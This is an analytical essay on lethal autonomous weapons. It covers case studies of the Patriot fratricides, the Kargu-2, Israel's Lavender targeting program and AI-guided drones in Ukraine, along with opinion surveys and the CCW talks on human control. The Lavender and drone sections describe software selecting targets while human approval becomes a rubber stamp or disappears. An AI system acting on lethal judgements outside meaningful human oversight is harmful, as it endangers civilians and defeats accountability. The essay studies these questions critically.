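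The record is unusually good because the ship's computers logged what the sensors detected, and investigators could compare this with the crew's memories. After the inquiry, Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face disciplinary action. It was easy to name the person who had ordered the attack because a human had made the decision, but this did not ensure that he would answer for it in any way the victims' families would recognise.

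Asaro could say that Rogers lacked the time and good information that proper approval requires. That seems fair, but Rogers had a trained crew, some of the best sensors of the period and several minutes to decide. If his decision falls short, so will many other decisions people make in battle.

### The Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, one British and one American, killing three airmen. The Patriot can work in semi-automatic or automatic mode. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, published an account by the psychologist John Hawley, who had known the system since the late 1970s. He described it as one of the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat, meaning it could apply lethal force with little direct human oversight.

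The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated what went wrong. The Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Relying on automation in this way would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up, but in Iraq the Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 allied flights.

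With 41,000 allied flights and only nine engagements of real missiles, even a low error rate made trusting the software dangerous. If it had mistaken one allied flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside 9 real ones, and an operator who believed every alarm would have been wrong 82% of the time. The system did far better than this, shooting down two friendly aircraft. But those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements, which is presumably the source of the 18% rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

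The operators were also badly prepared to catch the software's mistakes. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a July 2003 army briefing that said the army had spent 12 years training Patriot officers to focus on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

The board called the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" because none of the nine missiles did any damage. Nobody denied the shootdowns, but their causes are less certain. The full report is classified, and the board said it often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises, and batteries had poor communication links with other air defences. Better communications might have saved the airmen even with the same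 degree of automation.

The board recommended more "operator oversight and control", which is similar to Asaro's conclusion but for a different reason. It wanted people more involved only because it expected them to prevent mistakes.

The Patriot's role was to shoot down missiles, and the arbitrariness argument does not cover weapons that attack objects. The deaths in Iraq show that this exemption depends on the software distinguishing missiles from aircraft with people inside. Still, nobody had assigned the software to decide whether to kill airmen. It misidentified their aircraft, so the case against the Patriot in 2003 concerns accuracy and training.

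### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described its role in Libya, where forces supporting the Government of National Accord had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other munitions, hunted down convoys and soldiers. It added that operators could use the autonomous weapons without a data link, which amounted to "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

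The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone, though many people took the passage to describe the first such killing. The passage names several kinds of weapon together and does not say which of them hit whom. The Kargu-2's presence in Libya does not show how it was used there, because people can operate it either manually or autonomously, as KPBS (2021) reported.

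Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM rejected the claim about its drone. The denial is weak evidence by itself, since a manufacturer has obvious reasons to make it. The panel and the company mainly disagreed about what the drone could do, and neither described a particular attack in enough detail to show which choices the operator made and which the software made.

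A drone may attack without a data link because it searches for targets on its own or because someone chose a target before the connection failed, so the missing data link does not show which happened either. The panel's word "find" suggests a search, but it describes a capability, not an observed attack.

### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

Lavender is a program that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so that the Israeli army can consider them as bombing targets. It only recommends targets, and people authorise the attacks, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It is relevant to version A, where the officer also approves what software recommends.

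*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described the program of that name. It relied on six intelligence officers, according to a blog at Utrecht University. In Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. The data also included some civil defence workers. At one point the list contained as many as 37,000 people, and the army knew that it was right only about 90% of the time.

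According to an extract in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone, or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". He said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were wrongly included. These figures are only illustrations, since 37,000 was the reported peak and the army did not attack everybody on the list.

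What an officer checks may matter more than how long the check takes. Confirming that a target is male will catch the program's mistake if it has marked a woman, but not if it has marked a male civil defence worker. An officer could have made this check correctly every time and still approved most of the program's errors.

Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender existed. The army replied that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans still make the key decisions, according to an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Fortune could not verify the claims of the officers, who did not give their names.

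The army's reply and the officers' accounts could both be true, because a recommendation is formally advisory even when an officer accepts it after 20 seconds. To establish how closely the officers reviewed recommendations, an investigator would need logs of how long each officer looked, which files they opened and how many recommendations they refused.

If the officers' account is accurate, these approvals fail at least two of Asaro's conditions, because the officers had neither time to deliberate nor good information. They may have had suitable training. It is doubtful that they would have to answer for a mistake, since the army had given them "sweeping approval" to adopt the lists, according to the investigation quoted by Common Dreams. Asaro would then have to treat the resulting deaths much as he treats those in version B, even though a person authorised every attack.

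People had also made judgements earlier, when they chose the characteristics, decided which scores were high enough and accepted a 10% error rate. But an army that relies on those judgements, as a defender of version B relies on the commander's, can no longer cite the officer's approval as the safeguard.

### Finishing an attack that a person has chosen

Much of the recent evidence about weapons that attack without a radio link comes from the war in Ukraine. Most of the autonomy there is terminal guidance, in which software controls the last stage of a flight. A pilot chooses a target on the drone's video feed and hands control to the software, which tracks the target and steers towards it. Both armies want terminal guidance because jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact.

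VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a strike near the village of Borysivka, where Ukrainian troops believed a Russian drone team was using abandoned warehouses. Two pilots had already lost ordinary drones to jamming, so a third, Lipa, flew a semi-autonomous model called Bumblebee. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the picture with a digital map. Lipa then locked onto the target and flipped a switch. The drone lost contact with both men as it dived but still hit the outer wall, though nobody knows whether it hurt anyone.

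The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, based on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. The study put the hit rate of small piloted drones at 10 to 20% without this kind of software and 70 to 80% with it. Crews who had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. One company sells a module for $50 to $100.

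On the standard definition, a Bumblebee used in this way is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. Lipa and his navigator knew which building they were attacking and why, but they gave up the power to stop the attack. If a child had come out of the warehouse in the last seconds, neither man could have called off the strike, just as a gunner can't call back a shell he has fired.

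Some systems also leave the timing of an attack to software. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike among themselves. This takes another decision away from the pilot, but deciding when to attack a position is different from deciding which people or objects to attack.

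### Selecting the target without a link

Claims that drones have selected their own targets are more recent and harder to check. The most direct came in June 2026, when the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. Tom's Hardware called the interview the most compelling evidence yet that humans had died at the sole discretion of an AI.

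Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026) gives more of the interview. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" to look for targets. They sent back no video. Soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area, found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and inferred that the autonomous drones had destroyed them.

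Nobody recorded the attacks, and there was heavy fighting in the area, so something else might have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy was not there, he did not name the unit, and his company had supplied the technology. The Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions about the test. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, adds that reports of pre-programming raise doubts about whether the drones selected their own targets.

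If the account is true, the test is close to version B but disturbingly less selective. The commander in version B at least tells the drone to look for rifles, whereas Kokhanovskyy said the drones would destroy everything they found in the zone. If the Ukrainian unit knew that only enemy soldiers were there, someone had applied the rule of distinction before the launch. Otherwise, the people who gave the instruction to destroy everything ignored the rule, and the fault was theirs.

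Most of the evidence on Russian systems comes from wreckage. Ukrainian military intelligence examined a drone called the V2U and concluded that its Nvidia computer allowed it to select targets. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists an Intel wireless adapter among the drone's parts, so the onboard computer alone did not rule out a communications link. McAuliffe writes that versions from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication.

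A much better documented attack took place on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and many other journalists picked up the story from the New York Times. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Once it was near, its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise.

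Ukrainian investigators say they found no antennas on drones of this type. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, adds that the drone was flying with about five others and that none of them transmitted radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody approved the final strike, but it does not show that the software selected a target, since a missile aimed at fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The important evidence is the unencrypted computer, which held terrain images for navigation and, according to Ukrainian officials, code showing what the drone would attack.

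Reporters photographed the computers inside two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But as Meduza points out, the article does not show wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the interpretation of the code comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. According to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, she also says the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

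Even on the Ukrainian account, the software was searching for a tank at the petrol station and did not select Bubynets or the two men. The drone hit a wall on the way. People seem to have made the worst choice, which was to send the drone to a place where civilians were likely to be. Local officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at pumps and tanks in petrol stations. A pilot watching the video might have seen a young woman running and turned away, or at least missed the wall, but a pilot willing to attack a petrol station might also have carried on.

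Ukraine may be using target selection more widely against vehicles. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes says that Ukraine can send hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that a Hornet can select a truck or an armoured vehicle without a connection to its pilot (Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*).

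These analysts describe what the Hornet can do, but someone may have been watching during at least some of the attacks, since Ukrainian units have posted videos of drone strikes far behind the front. Where nobody was watching, the Hornet worked like version B, except that it attacked trucks, which had drivers, instead of riflemen. Searching 100 miles away is also more like searching a whole province than an empty desert, because the person who launches the drone cannot know who will be on the road.

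In April 2026 the Decoder was still reporting CSIS's view that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an autonomous weapon. In September an expert told the Ukrainian agency UNN that fully autonomous weapons were premature, because a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might make an error and threaten civilians or its own side. But in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, he also described a drone that many people would call an autonomous weapon, which searches for and identifies its target by itself after an operator guides it to an area.

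Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has confirmed that his country tested drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. McAuliffe thinks drones with any AI guidance are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used, although reliable numbers do not exist. Even less is certain outside Ukraine. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners cite a growing number of reports that armies are testing and deploying autonomous weapons, but A News cautions that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

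### How much a person decided

Labels such as "human in the loop" are a poor guide to how much human judgement went into these attacks. If the +972 sources are right, a Lavender officer was in the loop and used that role to check whether a target was male. Lipa and his navigator lost contact with their drone before it struck, but they had looked at one building and compared it with a map, and they knew why they were attacking it. Anyone who values human deliberation should prefer their attack to the officer's, even though software completed it.

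A government that wants meaningful human control would have to examine the decisions of the people who planned the operation as well as the approval itself. In Zaporizhzhia, a rule requiring a pilot to approve the last few seconds of the attack would not have changed the choice of a petrol station as the target.

These records can't prove or refute the claim that every decision by a machine to kill is arbitrary. A recording of the test near Bakhmut might show the drones hitting two enemy soldiers with no civilians in sight, but Asaro could accept that the recording is accurate and still say that the soldiers were owed a human decision.

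Disasters do not settle the argument either. More deaths like those in Zaporizhzhia would be a strong reason to ban drones of that type, but they would not show that an accurate weapon wrongs a lawful target.

We cannot judge from these cases whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. The cases became public because something went badly wrong, a source was alarmed, or a manufacturer wanted to talk about his product. A fair comparison would have to include attacks that software proposed and an officer rightly refused, which armies have little reason to publish.

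## Opinion surveys as evidence of public conscience

The Martens Clause refers to the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience", and opponents of autonomous weapons cite opinion polls to show what those dictates are. Human Rights Watch invoked the clause in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The political scientist Charli Carpenter then ran a survey to test whether Americans found the weapons as repugnant as the organisation claimed. Lawyers dispute whether public conscience can make a weapon illegal. Even if it can't, polls could still matter if, as Amoroso thinks, public conscience helps to determine what counts as inhumane.

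### What pollsters have asked

In the survey that Carpenter (2013) described, about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Military personnel, veterans and their families opposed them more strongly than other people, and active-duty troops opposed them most. Ipsos, a polling company, later polled people in many countries about the weapons. It ran the second and third of these polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinates.

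| Fieldwork | Respondents | Opposed | In favour or not opposed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 11,500 adults in about 25 countries | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 18,795 adults in 26 countries | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 20,505 adults in 28 countries | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The rise after 2017 may partly reflect a change in which countries were surveyed. In the last poll, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, majorities opposed the weapons even in countries that were developing them, including Russia (58%), the United States (55%), China (53%) and Israel (53%).

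However, an average across countries does not quite measure the opinion of humanity. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) reported that 50% of Indian respondents supported the weapons, while at least 74% opposed them in Turkey, South Korea and Hungary. India has many times the combined population of those three countries, so the result depends on whether countries are weighted equally or by population.

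These polls are now mainly of historical interest, because few respondents had reason to think armies were using the weapons they were asked about. More recent polls are mostly American, and their results vary widely with the question. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose when people imagined another country working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

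Opposition looks much stronger when respondents are asked who should decide to use lethal force. On 25 February 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. According to Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Equal shares of Democrats and Republicans agreed. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported that, in the same poll, 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment.

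These answers are compatible with Gallup's, because someone may want the army to develop a weapon in case a rival does and still want a person to approve every strike.

Some of the questions were loosely worded. In a March 2026 poll of 2,200 adults by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment rather than "being left entirely to AI systems" (Rocco, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*). The commander who launches version B could agree with that, because he chose the area and the targets himself. Another question, published with the full results (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), asked about safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons together, so a respondent who worried only about surveillance would presumably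 have said yes.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that asked about both the principle and an application of it. Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries early in 2026. One statement was that no machine should ever decide who lives or dies "without human control". Average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, was above 6 in most of the countries.

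The same people rated an AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". In every country this was the least popular of six military uses of AI, but only in the United Kingdom was its average rating, 3.89, below the middle of the scale. The average was 4.31 in the United States and 4.87 in Spain. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

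Taken literally, the principle rules out the system. Respondents may have pictured tanks instead of people, or thought that whoever switched the system on was in control. The word "defence" probably made the system more acceptable too, and the question assumed that the system would hit only the enemy. But agreement with a general statement about machines and death is a poor guide to whether people will accept a particular weapon when it is described to them.

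### Whether a poll can measure conscience

Sparrow distinguishes the public conscience from what polls measure, for roughly this reason. Someone whose conscience forbids an act has usually thought about it and feels bound not to do it even when it would be useful. A poll records a quick answer from people who may never have considered the subject and who lose nothing by objecting.

Many people seem to have no settled view. In France, 326 of Jungherr and colleagues' 1,000 respondents gave no rating for the autonomous defence system, compared with 96 who gave none for the statement of principle.

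In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how firmly Americans held their opinions on autonomous weapons. Among participants given no context, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. He told others that the weapons would protect American troops, that they worked better than the alternatives, or that they worked no better. Support rose when the weapons seemed more useful. He concluded that it was too early to say public opposition showed a violation of the Martens Clause.

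Carpenter objected on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that leading questions can produce almost any answer. In her view, Horowitz had given people only reasons to favour the weapons, and had measured when they would set their morals aside for practical reasons. She pointed out that 50% remained opposed even under favourable assumptions. That is no lower than the 48% who objected without any context, so the two figures probably come from different questions or groups, and comparing them doesn't show how much opinion shifted.

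In his reply, Horowitz (2016) said he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested whether opinion depended on context, because politicians and campaigners will supply a context in any real debate. He left out any claim that the weapons were worse than others because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them without being told this. He added that a plain question about autonomous weapons mixes attitudes to autonomy with attitudes to weapons, since a pacifist will object to any weapon, autonomous or not.

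Carpenter's argument about conscience is the stronger one, because people who accept a weapon to protect their own side may still think it wrong. She also asked her respondents to explain their answers in their own words, which gives some evidence of whether they felt a moral obligation. Most supporters wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles, and some feared a dystopian future.

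But her objection does not apply to every fact that changes people's minds. She accepts that wanting to protect civilians is a moral reason to support the weapons, so someone who changes sides on learning that fewer civilians would die may be following their conscience.

Her method doesn't ensure that respondents reflect either, since they can write down a first reaction as easily as tick a box. Researchers could come closer by giving a random group of people several days with experts from both sides, then asking for their views and reasons. Even so, Horowitz is right that "the bar for speaking for humanity" should be high.

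### Telling people that the machine is safer

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran an experiment that avoids both problems. They varied the risk to civilians, which is a moral consideration, and had people choose between two drones, so that a general dislike of weapons would not affect the result.

In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated operation against the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village. He could use a drone whose human pilot chose the target, or one whose program chose it "without further human input". This is close to the choice between versions A and B, although a pilot has more control than an officer who only approves proposals.

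All participants read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents, and some also read figures comparing the two risks in earlier operations. The table gives the effect as an odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of choosing the autonomous drone grew from one row to the next. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the piloted one.

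| What participants read about the risk of misidentifying civilians | Odds ratio against the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | – | 7% |
| The same for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Slightly lower for the autonomous drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 1.2 | about 66% |

Rosendorf and colleagues reported the 7%. The other shares are estimates from applying the odds ratios to that figure in turn. The last increase was small enough to be due to chance.

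Part of the initial aversion came from an assumption that the machine would make more mistakes. When a separate group of 300 Americans estimated the risks for themselves, they put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, summarises a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

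Another group in the Nigerian scenario read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. Participants may have doubted that officers would be held accountable, since armies do not always keep such promises. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but people who thought so were no less likely to choose one.

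### What people object to

Opponents in the last Ipsos poll could give several reasons. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), 66% said that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 53% that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might fail technically. The first reason sounds like the arbitrariness argument. Since 61% of respondents were opposed, roughly 40% of all respondents chose that reason.

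But a moral objection to autonomous weapons can be about results. A person may firmly believe that machines must not kill, mainly because she expects them to kill the wrong people. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two large American surveys to distinguish people who object to something inherent in the weapons from people who object to what they expect the weapons to do. They found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

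The two objections are difficult to separate in ITIF's poll. Of those surveyed, 79% wanted a human always to make the final decision, and 75% said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. At least 54% must have agreed with both, and the poll does not show whether they would still hold one belief if they gave up the other.

The Nigerian experiment gives a better indication, because one group read that the drones were equally likely to hit civilians. About 87% of that group still wanted the human pilot. Some may have distrusted the figures or expected the autonomous drone to fail in other ways. In the survey of 1,037 people, beliefs about which drone would accomplish the mission affected the choice. But some participants who had read no comparison of the risks explained their choice by writing that killing should be "done by human hands",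 or that a computer has no compassion. Many Americans probably prefer a human decision for its own sake.

Most of them do not seem to regard it as an absolute requirement, though. A majority chose the autonomous drone once its risk to civilians was slightly lower. Someone who switches for this reason may still think that machine killing is wrong in itself, but that killing more civilians is worse. This view is close to that of Purves and colleagues, who accept that other reasons can outweigh their objection, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that every such killing violates the right to life. By contrast, Carpenter notes that most Americans continued to oppose torture in surveys that described it as effective.

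About a third of participants still chose the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer. If they believed the figures, they are the most likely to agree with the arbitrariness argument. The planned experiment *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* would compare about 1,500 Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons and AI judges. The results could show whether people share Asaro's sense that the same objection applies on the battlefield and in the courtroom.

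Human dignity plays a smaller part in public opinion than in the philosophical debate. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do so, but 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two. People who were more concerned about dignity were more likely to choose the piloted drone. However, one of the three questions measuring that concern asked whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, so the link exists partly because the two measures overlap.

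Public opinion is directly relevant to Sparrow's argument that sending a robot treats people like vermin, because whether an act expresses contempt depends partly on custom. If most Americans see no difference in dignity between the two drones, the custom his argument relies on may not exist there, though people facing the drones might answer differently. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that the nine countries they surveyed include no active conflict zone, such as Ukraine.

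Even a unanimous poll would not prove that the man in the drone case was wronged. Horowitz mentions that public attitudes toward same-sex marriage have changed over time, and few people on either side would say that its morality changed with the polls. A principled objection that people still hold when better informed deserves an explanation, but it needs an argument to show that it is right.

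## What governments have accepted about human control

Governments can make law without a treaty. If they generally kept a person in charge of each use of lethal force because they believed the law required it, doing so would become a duty under customary law. The commander who launched version B would then have broken humanitarian law even if the Martens Clause by itself required nothing of him, and the man's death would have been arbitrary in the International Court of Justice's sense of the word.

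### Practice and the sense of obligation

Governments do many things regularly without thinking that the law requires them to. For example, they lower their flags out of courtesy when a foreign leader dies, but a government that didn't would break no law. Lawyers therefore look for *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required.

This belief is hard to detect in military policy. An army might have an officer approve every strike because it distrusts its software, fears hitting its own troops, or has lawyers who think the law requires approval. The three policies look identical from outside, and only the last is evidence of a legal rule.

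The International Court of Justice applied this test in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. No state had used such a weapon in war since 1945, and the UN General Assembly had passed a series of resolutions condemning their use. The court still found no customary ban. States disagreed about whether decades of restraint reflected a legal duty, and some openly relied on nuclear deterrence. The court accepted that a resolution can be evidence of what states believe the law to be, depending on its content and how states adopted it. But many states had voted against these resolutions or abstained, so the resolutions showed deep concern but not a shared belief that the law banned nuclear weapons.

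The case for a customary duty to have a human decide each use of force has weaker support, because there is no comparable record of restraint. Armies have used mines and radar-homing missiles for decades, and some are returning to mines. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions that some European states recently withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Governments may not suspend the ban on arbitrary killing in an emergency, so those that withdrew presumably do not believe that every death by mine violates it.

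### Three standards

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, since the directive also sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons. In some cases, a commander's choice of area, period and targets may be enough to meet the standard.

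According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control" in the CCW talks. The directive is also poor evidence of *opinio juris*, because it is the department's own policy and the department can change it.

The United States helped draft eleven guiding principles that the CCW's expert group had adopted by 2019. As the Lieber Institute explains, one of them is that governments cannot delegate human responsibility for obeying the law to machines. That is close to Asaro's premise that a machine cannot receive a commander's authority. But he concludes that nobody may automate the decision to kill, whereas the United States concludes that the commander remains responsible even when it is automated. Both conclusions are compatible with the principle, so its adoption does not support Asaro's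 over the American one.

The Red Cross proposes a stricter rule. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests treaty language banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target description represents people. The Ottawa Treaty uses almost the same words as the quoted phrase to define an anti-personnel mine. Version B would be illegal under this rule no matter how carefully the commander had watched the desert, even if it had an abort button.

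The proposal also restricts autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. Other objects become targets only because of how someone is using them. In the ICRC's example, a bus carries soldiers for a while, and an autonomous weapon might attack the bus after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

Neither rule would require a human in the loop for attacks on tanks, although tanks usually have people inside. A weapon could find a tank by itself and kill the crew without anyone having decided to kill them. This exception would be indefensible if every killing without a human decision were arbitrary. It makes sense if the aim is to prevent mistakes, because a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter, who can be mistaken for a farmer.

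The ICRC's stated reasons are mostly of this kind. It worries about civilians and about soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police might use such weapons, probably in violation of human rights law, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them. As in 2021, it presents its proposals as additions to existing humanitarian law.

The Holy See's position is the closest to Asaro's. It belongs to the CCW, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists it among 40 states that had called for new law by the end of that year. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. This principle makes no exception for accurate machines, and taken literally it would protect the tank crew as well as the man with the rifle. In the same speech, the Pope asked for a ban on using these weapons, starting with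 a commitment to greater human control. Neither his moral principle nor his request for new rules is a claim about what customary law already contains.

### The dispute over two words

The CCW's group of governmental experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument", provisions that states might later put into a treaty or a weaker document. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then, most of the debate about the role of humans was over paragraph 36, which deals with judgement and control.

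Earlier drafts had asked for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Al-Monitor, the draft in March 2026 presented such judgment and control as a way to ensure that weapons complied with humanitarian law. During the last week of talks, the chair suggested reversing the order to "control and human judgment". An unofficial transcript among the records of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates spent much of an afternoon on the change.

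Israel thought the older phrase could lead people to believe that a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It wanted wording that allowed people to exercise judgement by designing the system, setting its limits, planning the mission or deciding to activate it. The United Kingdom also preferred the new wording, because it regards human mechanisms as only some of the controls an army needs. Canada preferred the old phrase but thought that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. Greece accepted the new wording because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control.

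Other delegations wanted more human control. Bangladesh warned that human involvement should not become "merely remote or procedural". One proposal would have required that people remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operated. Singapore objected that this would amount to constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy. It also argued that nobody can intervene meaningfully when an air defence system has seconds to respond.

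Singapore has a good objection to a rule for all autonomous weapons. But a rule that applied only to weapons aimed at people would not cover most air defences, because they shoot at missiles and aircraft. Singapore's example therefore does not show that it would be impractical to keep a radio link open to version B and let the commander call off the search.

In the same debate, according to the United Nations transcript, the Red Cross's representative agreed with Switzerland, Ireland, France and others that humanitarian law does "not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon system itself". The representative said that existing rules require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them, and that this was not a new standard.

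Anyone who claims that the law already requires a human decision for each use of force has to explain this statement. The Red Cross and Ireland both want stricter rules on autonomous weapons, so neither had a motive to understate what the law demands. Panama came closer to the claim when it said that distinction, proportionality and precautions require a great deal of human control and reasoning. But a commander can do a great deal of reasoning before launching a weapon, and Panama did not say that someone must reason again before each shot.

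Requiring control over a weapon's effects still limits its use. The commander could anticipate what version B would do in thirty minutes over the desert, but not in a month over a province. The Red Cross acknowledged that the draft set no maximum area or period, so lawyers would have to decide where the limit falls between these cases.

### What the adopted text kept and lost

According to Human Rights Watch, the final report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the United Nations preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the text also specifies how people exercise this control and includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Russia and the United States joined the consensus, so they have at least agreed that a lawful attack with an autonomous weapon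 needs some human judgement at some point.

The text requires this judgement as a means of obeying the law. Defenders of the arbitrariness argument think a human decision is necessary even when an attack would be lawful without one, and nothing in these descriptions of the report supports that view. If a commander's planning is enough to make the attack in the desert lawful, the requirement is already met when the drone takes off.

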